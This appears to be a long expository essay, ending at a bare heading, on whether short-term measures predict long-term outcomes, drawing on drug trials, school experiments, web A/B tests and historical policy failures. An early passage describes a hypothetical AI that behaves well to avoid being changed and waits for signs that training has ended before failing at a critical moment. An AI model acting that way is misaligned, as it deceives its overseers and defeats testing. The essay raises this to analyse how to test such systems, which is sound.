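There are finitely many programs of a given length L. Among those that eventually print 0, one takes the longest, and the time it takes is called BB(L). If a program of length L has printed only 1s for that long, it will never print 0. But BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. If a computer could calculate BB(L), or even an upper limit for it, it could decide whether any program ever prints 0 by running it for that long, and no general method for deciding that exists.

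A short program can run for a very long time before its output changes. For example, it could print 1 repeatedly, 9^(9^9) times, and then print 0. That number has about 370 million digits, but the expression 9^(9^9) takes up almost no space in the program.

The average waiting time across programs of length L also outgrows any computable function. Even if all but the program with the longest wait were easy to check, the average would be BB(L) divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially. The problem remains if we allow only programs that do little computation at each step, a restriction Demski and Garrabrant consider because a system may need time to plan a betrayal. A slightly longer program can spread the same wait over more steps.

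This argument concerns complete certainty in the worst case, and it doesn't show that delayed failures are common. In practice, people accept small risks. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, so passing them all is good evidence that a system fails less often than that. Real systems also run for a limited time, and developers don't pick programs at random and can often understand part of what they have built.

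The figure of 3,000 tests is reassuring only if real use resembles the tests. Demski and Garrabrant worry about a system that pursues its own aims, behaves well in order to be kept, and looks for signs that training has ended. Such a system would fail when failure does the most damage, rather than at random. Developers could stage many fake deployments during training, but good average results on those wouldn't rule out one failure at a critical moment. A long record of passed tests is therefore weaker evidence about a system that could gain by waiting than about a bridge or a calculator.

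### Forecasts and cluelessness

When nobody can wait for the result, people have to rely on forecasts. There is little evidence about how accurate forecasts are over decades, because checking them takes decades. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

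Some experts can therefore forecast further ahead than others on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, which made forecasting easier. The school authority's task is also harder because it has to predict how earnings would differ with and without the new reading method. Even after 30 years, it can observe only one of those outcomes for each pupil.

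The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that small actions change who meets whom and which children are born, and that these effects continue for as long as there are people. If so, the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny part of the total, and it seems that nobody knows which actions have the best consequences, a problem known as cluelessness.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that much of this is harmless. Delaying a stranger for a minute could lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could not delaying them. With no reason to think either is more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. The hard cases have specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives may change the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better and that it would be worse. More data on the saved children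 wouldn't settle which arguments are right.

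## How well short-term measures predict long-term outcomes

Some researchers have compared early results with long-run ones. The best-known case is in medicine, where doctors often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. For instance, they may measure the size of a tumour instead of how long patients live.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

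A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that the heart then pumps too little blood, and that the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and often fatal rhythm. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors hoped they would also prevent sudden deaths.

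The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that hope. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary of the design, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Patients first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine openly. Only those whose extra heartbeats were suppressed by a drug entered the main trial, so everyone in it had already passed the local test. The main trial randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

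In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
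| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, and most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Watching for milder problems might not have given any warning, because the groups didn't differ in non-fatal events such as fainting, heart failure or another heart attack.

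The moricizine trial continued until August 1991, when the researchers stopped it too. In the first 14 days of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who got a placebo or nothing.

In a smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, the surrogate favored the drug even though more patients died on it than on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes the trial, in which Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide to 48 patients with a suspected heart attack and a placebo to 47. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients with heart recordings had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and Cowley and colleagues concluded that the drug was effective against arrhythmia. But by then 9 of the lorcainide patients had died, compared with 1 on placebo. The recordings covered only patients who were alive and still in the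 study, so they left out anyone who had died of an arrhythmia.

CAST changed medical practice, perhaps too broadly. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended its warning to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there was no relevant data. Only 19% of CAST patients had had a procedure to widen their coronary arteries, and another 19% had had bypass surgery, so many probably still had poor blood flow to the heart. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, may not apply to different patients.

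### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. Among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome must not depend on the treatment:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Among patients with the same number of extra beats, those who take the drug should be just as likely to die as those who don't. The criterion fails if the drug affects survival in a way that the extra beats don't reflect.

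Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 similar patients don't. The drug sharply reduces the number of patients with many extra heartbeats, but it raises the risk of death by 4 percentage points for everyone who takes it.

| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Many extra beats | 500 patients, 30 deaths (6%) | 100 patients, 10 deaths (10%) |
| Few extra beats | 500 patients, 10 deaths (2%) | 900 patients, 54 deaths (6%) |
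| Total | 40 deaths | 64 deaths |

A doctor who knew only the death rates without the drug would expect 24 deaths with it (6% of 100 plus 2% of 900). That would be 16 fewer deaths than without the drug, but the drug actually causes 24 more. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with better survival, but the treatment still harms people. Patients with few extra beats have better survival in both columns, so checking that correlation again among patients on the drug wouldn't reveal the problem. Comparing patients with few extra beats across the two columns would reveal it, because 2% of them die without the drug and 6% die with it.

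The paradox can also occur without a side effect. For example, a treatment might raise a health score by 2 points in each of nine patients and lower it by 5 in a tenth, frailer patient. Each point adds one day of life for the nine and ten days for the tenth. The scores rise by 13 points in total, but the patients lose a total of 32 days of life. The average score misleads, even though a higher score helps every patient, because the score drops in the patient whose lifespan depends on it most.

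Checking Prentice's criterion requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people, so it can't be done until the long trial is over. The surrogate saves time only if the result carries over to the next drug. Encainide and flecainide suppressed extra heartbeats in patients but later killed some of them, so a surrogate that worked for one drug could fail for another that affects the heart differently.

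### Cancer drugs approved early

CAST is a single, extreme case, but cancer drugs come closer to showing how often a short-term measure predicts a long-term benefit. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases based on their effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit.

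In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 2013 and 2017, counting each cancer a drug was approved to treat as a separate use. After more than five years, 20 (43%) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in confirmatory trials. Another 19 (41%) had not, and the results for 7 (15%) weren't available yet.

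AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that companies had withdrawn 22% of the 46 uses and that another 15% were still in trials. The remaining 63% had regular approval, more than the 43% with a proven benefit. Confirmatory trials can also rely on surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of a wider set of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on one.

A more recent study, *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), covers 90 uses approved between 2012 and 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30. The effect on survival is unknown for the other 33. The FDA counts the benefit of 51 of the 90 uses as verified, but at least 24 of those 51 have no demonstrated survival gain. A few drugs accounted for most of the years of life gained.

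In each study, about half of the uses with known results succeeded, but the missing results may well be worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 uses that eventually won regular approval, those with the largest benefits tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. If this also holds for drugs still in trials, the final success rate will be lower than half.

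These figures don't mean that half the drugs harmed patients, as the CAST drugs did. Some may have no effect on survival, and a trial can miss a real effect if it is too small or if patients in the comparison group later take the drug. Some patients also got an effective drug years earlier than they would have otherwise. But approvals increasingly rely on surrogates that are further removed from survival. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. Fewer approvals now rely on survival, or on how long patients live without the cancer getting worse, and more rely on the share of patients whose tumours shrink.

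### Two experiments in Tennessee schools

Surrogates in medicine tend to fail by promising too much. In education, early tests have also promised too little.

Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programme for four-year-olds from low-income families had more applicants than places, so researchers could assign places by lottery. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 of the applicants through sixth grade, when they were about 12.

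At the end of the year, children who attended the programme did moderately better in literacy, language and maths, and kindergarten teachers rated them as better prepared for school. These early results came from a smaller group whose parents had agreed to extra testing. By third grade, the control group scored significantly higher in maths and science, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews studies of social programmes. Durkin and colleagues found that children offered a place scored lower on state tests from third to sixth grade, with the largest gap in sixth grade. These children also had more disciplinary problems, worse attendance and greater need for special education.

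About a third of the children without a place went to other programmes, such as private preschools or federal Head Start classes, according to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*. This could explain why the state programme did little good compared with the alternatives. It doesn't easily explain why the children who got a place ended up behind those who didn't, unless the other programmes were much better.

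Project STAR, an earlier experiment in the same state, had the opposite result. It randomly assigned more than 11,000 pupils and their teachers to smaller or larger classes between kindergarten and third grade. Small classes raised test scores, but much of the gain faded in later grades. Anyone judging the experiment by the later tests would have concluded that it achieved little.

Raj Chetty and colleagues linked the pupils to adult records and reported in 2011 that those from small classes were more likely to go to college. They found no significant effect of class size on earnings at 27, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Pupils who happened to be in a better kindergarten classroom, judged by their classmates' scores at the end of the year, earned more as adults. The effect of a better classroom on test scores faded too, but its effect on behaviour such as effort and initiative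 lasted. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) points out that smaller classes may therefore affect earnings through skills that tests don't fully capture.

STAR is also a reason to be careful about the pre-kindergarten results. Sixth-grade scores may predict adult outcomes better than a test at age five, but they are still a proxy, and STAR's pupils did better as adults than their later scores suggested. A similar recovery seems less likely for the pre-kindergarten group because their attendance and behaviour were worse, and STAR's effects had lasted in those areas.

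### Combining early measures

Several early measures together may miss less of what matters than a single one. Athey and colleagues combine them into a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome. Researchers first use older records of other people to learn how the early measures relate to the long-term outcome. They then run a new experiment, take the same early measures and predict each participant's long-term outcome. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

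Suppose that in the older records, the school completion rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. If a new teaching method raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the index predicts that the completion rate will rise by 4 percentage points (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1).

This gives the right answer on average under three assumptions:

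- **Unconfoundedness.** The groups in the experiment differ only by chance, or in known ways that researchers can adjust for.
- **Surrogacy.** The early measures together meet Prentice's criterion, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome that they don't reflect.
- **Comparability.** People with the same early measures and background have the same long-term outcomes, on average, in the older records and in the experiment.

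Random assignment satisfies the first condition, but the other two are hard to guarantee. Using more than one short-term measure can help. For example, an advertiser might count both clicks and time spent on the website, because a misleading advert may get clicks from people who leave immediately. Comparability can fail if the older records cover mostly honest adverts and the new advert is clickbait.

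Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues for Independence, a Californian job programme from the late 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set that result aside and tried to predict it from the early results in Riverside and the records of 13,725 people in three other places.

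| Early results available | Average effect on employment so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 6 years | 8.5 points | 6.4 points |

After 18 months, the index was close to the true long-run effect. The simple average was almost twice as high because the programme's effect later shrank. But the index was much too low after three months, and nobody could have known in 1990 that 18 months would be enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-run results, so that later studies of similar programmes can use them.

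The success also depended on assumptions that the data could contradict. With 18 months of results, the surrogacy assumption passed a statistical test, but the comparability assumption failed. People in Riverside ended up working about 1 percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early record. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so although the index got the sign right, the early data alone couldn't establish it.

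In other settings the index errs in both directions. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared it with nine long randomised trials in development economics. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which they attribute partly to missing surrogates. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how the index can overestimate effects. If a company usually follows one investment in a customer with others, the link between early measures and long-term outcomes in the older records includes gains from the later investments, so the index predicts too large an effect.

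### Search results, advertisements and films

Companies that run websites have far more data of this kind because they constantly run A/B tests on random groups of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year and that a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

A bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave users very poor results. Searches per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, according to Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Bing's leaders had set its share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so by these measures the bug looked like a success. People had to search again when they didn't find what they wanted, and the adverts looked better next to bad results.

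Kohavi and colleagues split the number of searches into three parts:

searches per month = users × sessions per user × searches per session

A session is a period of activity that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose a user has 10 sessions a month with 2 searches each, or 20 searches in total. If worse results lead the user to make 2.2 searches per session, the total rises to 22. But if the frustrated user then has only 9 sessions a month, the total falls to 19.8. Bing therefore decided to aim mainly for more sessions per user, since satisfied people return. It treats fewer searches per session as good only if users found what they wanted, because people who give up also search less.

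The bug's long-term harm was an inference, because nobody left it running to find out. Bing later made its results worse on purpose, and Sigerson and colleagues report that users worked harder to finish the same task, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. But high revenue isn't always a warning sign. Kohavi's *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book with the same main title, describes a new layout for Bing's adverts that raised revenue by 12% and set off an alarm meant to catch errors. The gain was real, held up in repeated tests and did no significant harm to the main measures of user experience.

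*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google studied changes in people's habits when they see more or worse adverts. A page with more adverts gets more clicks immediately, which hides any slow decline in people's willingness to click. Google therefore showed two groups of users different pages for about three months, then showed both groups the same page. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from what the users had learned.

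Google also picked new users at random each day and showed them the altered page for that day only, to track the change as it happened. These users saw the same page as the long-term group but hadn't had time to adjust to it. Good adverts made people more likely to click in future, and poor ones made them less likely. Google then cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which benefited both users and the business.

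In Google's data, habits moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, fast at first and then more slowly. Short tests measure only the beginning of such a change. Sigerson and colleagues mention that on social media, the effect of a new ranking on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows the same kind of curve, only about 15% of it has appeared after a week (1 − 2^(−7/30)).

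Netflix has checked how often short tests lead to the wrong decision. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 changes in 200 tests of the company's personalisation algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict each change's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, and the prediction never favoured a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

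Much of this agreement was easy to reach, because most changes had no significant effect by either measure. Of the changes that would have launched based on the 14-day prediction, 79% had a significant benefit over 63 days. The prediction identified only 65% of all the changes that had such a benefit. The two measures partly overlap, because the 63 days include the 14 days used for the prediction. Two months is also a short time for a company that hopes to keep its subscribers for years.

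The faster test may still be the better choice when mistakes are this mild. If it finds 65% of the good changes, Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to find as many as before. It could run up to four times as many, since each test would take two weeks instead of two months. This assumes that extra tests take few resources and that the new ideas are as good as the old ones.

The choice of early measure also matters. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways to decide which customers to target. Choosing customers by their revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing approach. The surrogate index, however, gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue from the second month onward.

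### How often short-term measures mislead

For Sigerson and colleagues' paper, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities met to compare their experience. They largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign between the short and the long run. Microsoft, for example, couldn't find any experiment in which a significant gain had become a significant loss, or the reverse. The size of an effect often changes, though. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%.

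The reversals they did report mostly involve the quality of what people see. Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and other low-quality content for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube ranked trashy videos lower. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A team that decided after three weeks would have dropped the change. Reversals can also happen in games that push players hard to spend money, and in some pricing experiments.

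Sigerson and colleagues admit that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop an experiment early when its effect is very large, and reserve long experiments for their most important changes, so the experiments with long-run results aren't typical. Published cases probably exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. But rare errors can still matter if they are consistently in the same direction. A platform that launches a hundred changes that each slightly favour clickbait may do more damage than any single experiment would show, and the paper doesn't cover methods for measuring that combined effect.

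The records from medicine, schools and websites can't be averaged into one error rate. A surrogate for a cancer drug counts as a failure if no benefit appears, which happened in about half the cases with known results. A short website test usually counts as a success if it gets the direction of the effect right. Most of these tests also judge small adjustments to a working product, whereas a new drug or a statewide school programme is much further from what people have already observed. The "long term" ranges from two months at Netflix to about two decades in STAR, and most companies measure long-term success by use or revenue, which may not reflect what is good for users.

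Past agreement between an early measure and the long-term outcome is also weak evidence that the two will still agree once people start working to raise the early measure. For example, one participant in the meeting said, a company may find that people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, and start sending everyone a notification on the seventh day. More people will open the app that day, but the company has no reason to expect more of them to still be using it after 60 days.

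## Well-meant measures that did harm later

Few public measures are tested even with the short experiments that companies run on their websites. People usually discover the late effects by going back to look, or when the damage becomes too large to miss. The quality of the evidence varies a lot across six well-known cases. The evidence comes from randomised trials in three cases, from a comparison of Chinese counties in one, and mostly from observation and modelling in the two about forests.

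### The Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study

In the 1930s Richard Cabot, a physician at Harvard, wanted to stop boys in working-class parts of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, from turning to crime. His subgoal was to give each boy a steady friendship with a good adult.

*Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes the design. Psychologists matched 650 boys in pairs on 142 characteristics, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. Wartime shortages reduced the sample to 506 boys in 1942. Counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The other boys got no special help.

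Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime in either direction, and many of the men later said the programme had helped them. McCord (1978), in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects*, traced more than 500 of the men. Those who'd had a counsellor were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes and to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness. They also had less prestigious jobs and more heart trouble or high blood pressure, and more of them had died before 35.

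Nobody knows why. In 1999 Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin traced much of the harm to boys who went to summer camp more than once, and suggested that troubled boys had encouraged one another's bad behaviour. That's plausible, but they looked for the explanation after they knew the result.

Later work has weakened the case for harm. Welsh and colleagues searched for the men again between 2016 and 2018 and found that 91.3% of the counselled group and 85.0% of the control group had died. Among the 235 pairs with complete records, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Slightly more of the counselled men had died before 40 (18 compared with 14), which could easily be chance. McCord's comparison also kept one boy from a pair when the other was missing, which loses some of the benefit of matching.

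But the share of men who have died is a weak test after 72 years, because it will eventually reach 100% in both groups. The time until death is more informative. At any given age, the counselled men died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.41), which is compatible with either no effect or substantial harm. Welsh and colleagues couldn't re-examine crime in old age. The safest conclusion is that a programme many participants valued didn't prevent crime and may have made some of their lives worse.

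### Oxygen for premature babies

In the early 1940s doctors came to believe that a hidden lack of oxygen caused much of the brain damage in premature babies. The parent goal was to keep these babies alive and healthy, and the subgoal was to give them plenty of oxygen. After the war, manufacturers built incubators that could supply high concentrations of oxygen continuously, and doctors used them even for babies with no symptoms. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a review of oxygen and premature birth, credits these incubators with better survival.

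*The Lesson of Retrolental Fibroplasia*, by William Silverman, a paediatrician who worked in New York at the time, begins with a routine home visit in Boston in February 1941. Stewart Clifford, another paediatrician, examined a three-month-old girl who had been born early. She was developing well, except that her eyes jerked and had turned cloudy. She had what doctors later called retrolental fibroplasia, in which the blood vessels of the retina grow abnormally and may scar and detach it. The first changes appear more than two months after birth. By 1953 the disease had blinded about 10,000 children, according to Silverman's book *Retrolental Fibroplasia*.

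Researchers proposed more than 50 causes and tested only four of them in prospective clinical trials. Early evidence could be misleading. At Silverman's own hospital, doctors gave a hormone called ACTH to 31 babies with early signs of the disease, and 25 went home with normal eyes. At another hospital, six out of seven untreated babies went blind. But when Silverman's hospital ran a randomised trial, about a third of the babies on ACTH went blind, compared with a fifth of the others, and more of the treated babies died. About three quarters of babies with the early signs recover without treatment, so 25 out of 31 was close to what the doctors could have expected without ACTH.

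Oxygen was hard to test because so many people were sure it was safe. When Arnall Patz, a young eye doctor in Washington, gave some babies less of it, the nurses thought he would kill them. Some of the older nurses turned the oxygen on at night and off before they went home in the morning. A larger trial in 18 hospitals settled the question in 1954. Scarring of the eyes occurred in 23% of the babies who got the usual oxygen and 7% of those who got less. Within a year doctors were giving less oxygen, and the epidemic ended.

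Restricting oxygen was also a subgoal that had passed only a limited test. Doctors now avoided concentrations above 40%. The trial seemed to show that this was safe, since 22% of the babies died in one group and 21% in the other. But only 68 babies had received unrestricted oxygen, so the result was compatible with a true difference of about ten percentage points in death rates. The trial also enrolled only babies who had survived for 48 hours.

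Signs that restricting oxygen had done harm came more than five years later. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, Mary Ellen Avery and Ella Oppenheimer found that from 1944 to 1948, when babies got oxygen freely, 8% of premature babies died in their first week, compared with 13% from 1954 to 1958, when oxygen was restricted. In England, Alison McDonald found that very premature babies who had spent longer on oxygen had more eye disease but less spastic diplegia, a form of cerebral palsy.

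Kenneth Cross, a British physiologist, then examined newborn deaths in England and Wales over 40 years. The death rate had fallen steadily for babies aged one to six days, but the decline in the first-day death rate was interrupted at about the time doctors began to restrict oxygen. Cross estimated about 700 extra deaths a year, or 16 for every case of blindness prevented. The trial could not have detected these deaths because it had left out babies who died on the first day.

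The figure of 16 is uncertain. Cross extended an old trend and attributed the whole gap to oxygen, though other changes in care could have contributed. Avery and Oppenheimer also compared different years, and concluded only that some babies may have needed more oxygen. But it is credible that restricting oxygen increased deaths. By the 1960s doctors could measure oxygen in small samples of blood, and *Retrolental Fibroplasia* reports that many babies with breathing trouble were short of it even in 40% oxygen. Modern randomised trials have found the same trade-off in a milder form, with lower oxygen targets reducing eye disease but increasing deaths. *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* describes the best range as still "unknown".

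### Keeping peanuts from infants

In 1998 the British Department of Health was worried about the rise in peanut allergy. It advised that babies with a family history of allergy should avoid peanuts until the age of three, as *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* recounts. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000, and also suggested waiting until two for eggs, according to *What is causing the rise in food allergy?*

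The goal was fewer children with allergies, and the subgoal was to keep peanuts away from babies. This seemed natural because avoiding peanuts does protect a child who is already allergic. Parents who followed the advice also saw nothing go wrong, since a baby who never eats peanuts can't react to eating them.

*Food introduction during the first year of life* describes a comparison between countries that gave a clue to the mistake. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among children in the United Kingdom, where babies avoided peanuts, as among children of the same ancestry in Israel, where babies commonly ate them. By then American and British authorities had withdrawn the advice to avoid peanuts, or were about to, for lack of evidence, but they didn't yet recommend giving them to babies. Withdrawing the advice had little effect by itself in Australia, where most parents continued to keep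 peanuts from their babies for the whole first year, according to *Real-World LEAP Implementation*.

*Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* summarises a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), that provided much clearer evidence in 2015. Researchers told the parents of half of 640 high-risk British babies, aged 4 to 11 months, to feed them peanut products at least three times a week. The other babies avoided peanuts completely. By the age of five, 17.2% of the children who avoided peanuts were allergic, compared with 3.2% of those who ate them, so early feeding prevented one case for about every seven babies fed peanuts. The researchers had excluded 76 babies who reacted strongly to a skin test, because feeding them peanuts would probably have been dangerous.

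It's less clear how many allergies the old advice caused. Peanut allergy was already rising before 1998, which was the reason for the advice. The trial also covered only high-risk babies, so its percentages can't be applied to everyone.

Food allergy diagnoses have fallen since the guidelines began to recommend early feeding. *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025) uses American medical records to compare children under three before and after the change. The share diagnosed with peanut allergy fell from 0.79% to 0.45%, and the share with any food allergy fell from 1.46% to 0.93%. The result fits the trial, but the study had no control group, so it can't show that the guidelines caused the whole decline, particularly since many American parents were slow to follow them. In a 2021 survey, only 17% said they had introduced peanuts before seven months.

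Early evidence may make the new advice look worse than the old. In *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions*, Chin, Doroudchi and colleagues (2025) found that visits for allergic reactions to food at the University of California, Los Angeles, rose from 21 to 109 per 10,000 emergency visits between 2013 and 2024 among babies up to the age of one. There was no such rise among children aged two to five. Chin and colleagues presume that some babies are already allergic when they first taste a food, and that parents now find out earlier. The most serious reactions, which needed repeated medication or a hospital stay, didn't become significantly more common.

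These figures come from only 350 visits in one hospital system, and the records list peanuts for just 17 of the 162 infant visits. But a hospital that judged the new advice by its emergency room visits might well want to return to the old advice.

### China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 China began a campaign to eliminate four pests: flies, mosquitoes, rats and sparrows. Sparrows were included because farmers complained that they ate grain. The parent goal was a larger harvest, and the subgoal was fewer sparrows. VoxDev, a website on development economics, argues that targeting sparrows wasn't irrational on its face.

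*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the campaign and tries to measure its effects. People destroyed nests, shot sparrows with slingshots and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed an estimated two billion sparrows in two years. But insects can make up 70% to 80% of a sparrow chick's diet. In 1959 insect outbreaks spread through the countryside, and trees in many cities lost their leaves.

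Zhu Xi, a biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned Mao Zedong against killing sparrows. Zhu told him that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to bring the birds back. He asked for more research before the government decided. Mao went ahead anyway. He replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests only in March 1960, after the academy had sent him a detailed report.

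Frank and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing counties with better and worse sparrow habitat. Harvests in both groups had followed similar trends until the campaign. Afterwards, a one-standard-deviation increase in habitat quality was associated with a 5.3% lower rice harvest and an 8.7% lower wheat harvest. Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows accounted for 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields during the Great Famine of 1959 to 1961.

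The government then made the shortage worse. It expected the campaign to raise harvests, and it demanded more grain from the counties that had lost more sparrows, although they had grown less. As late as 1960, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin declared that "crop yield has been growing steadily". Local officials had reason to exaggerate their harvests, which made the failure harder to see in the statistics. The estimated death toll is nearly two million.

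Popular accounts sometimes blame the whole famine on the sparrows. Estimates of the total number of deaths range from 16.5 million to 45 million, so even this new figure implies that the campaign caused between about 4% and 12% of them. The figure itself is also uncertain:

- Nobody counted sparrows at the time. Frank and colleagues estimated where they had lived from modern sightings, climate and soil.
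- Nobody kept systematic records of insect outbreaks, so the step from fewer sparrows to smaller harvests is an inference. It gets some support from sweet potatoes, which grow underground, where locusts do less damage. Their harvest rose in the same counties, although mostly after 1960, when the government let farmers grow them for themselves.
- The campaign coincided with the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to transform farming and industry at great speed. The results hold up when Frank and colleagues adjust for steel production, farm machinery and other differences, but they can adjust only for what someone recorded.

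### Spruce plantations in Germany

In the late 18th century, German states wanted a reliable supply of timber and income from their forests, so foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with rows of same-aged trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. Trees like these are easy to count, fell and sell, and a forester can predict how much wood they will yield.

The first crop often grew very well. The political scientist James Scott, who made the case famous in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), attributes this partly to the rich soil left by the old forest. Later crops lacked this advantage, and uniform stands were also more vulnerable to storms and insects. Scott quotes the forester Richard Plochmann, who put the loss in production at 20% to 30% over two or three generations of pure spruce. A crop takes about 80 years to mature, so the people who planted the first one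 didn't live to see how the second grew.

Single-species planting may not have caused all of the decline. Foresters had put spruce on many sites that didn't suit it, and villagers raked up fallen needles for their animals' bedding, which removed nutrients from the soil. Growth also didn't keep falling. In 2014 Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported that spruce and beech stands in Central Europe were adding wood 10% to 30% faster than in 1960, which they attributed mainly to warmer weather and longer growing seasons. Because so much else changed, comparing the first crop with the third can't isolate the effect of the planting method. But drought and bark beetles have killed large areas of German spruce since 2018.

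Even a real loss in the second crop might not have made the plantations a bad investment. If money earns 3% a year, income that arrives 80 years later is worth about a tenth as much, so a second crop that is 25% smaller costs only about 2.4% of the value of the first. Foresters who wanted only profit could reasonably have accepted that loss, but these foresters said they also wanted a forest that would last, and the loss was not acceptable under that goal.

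### Putting out every fire

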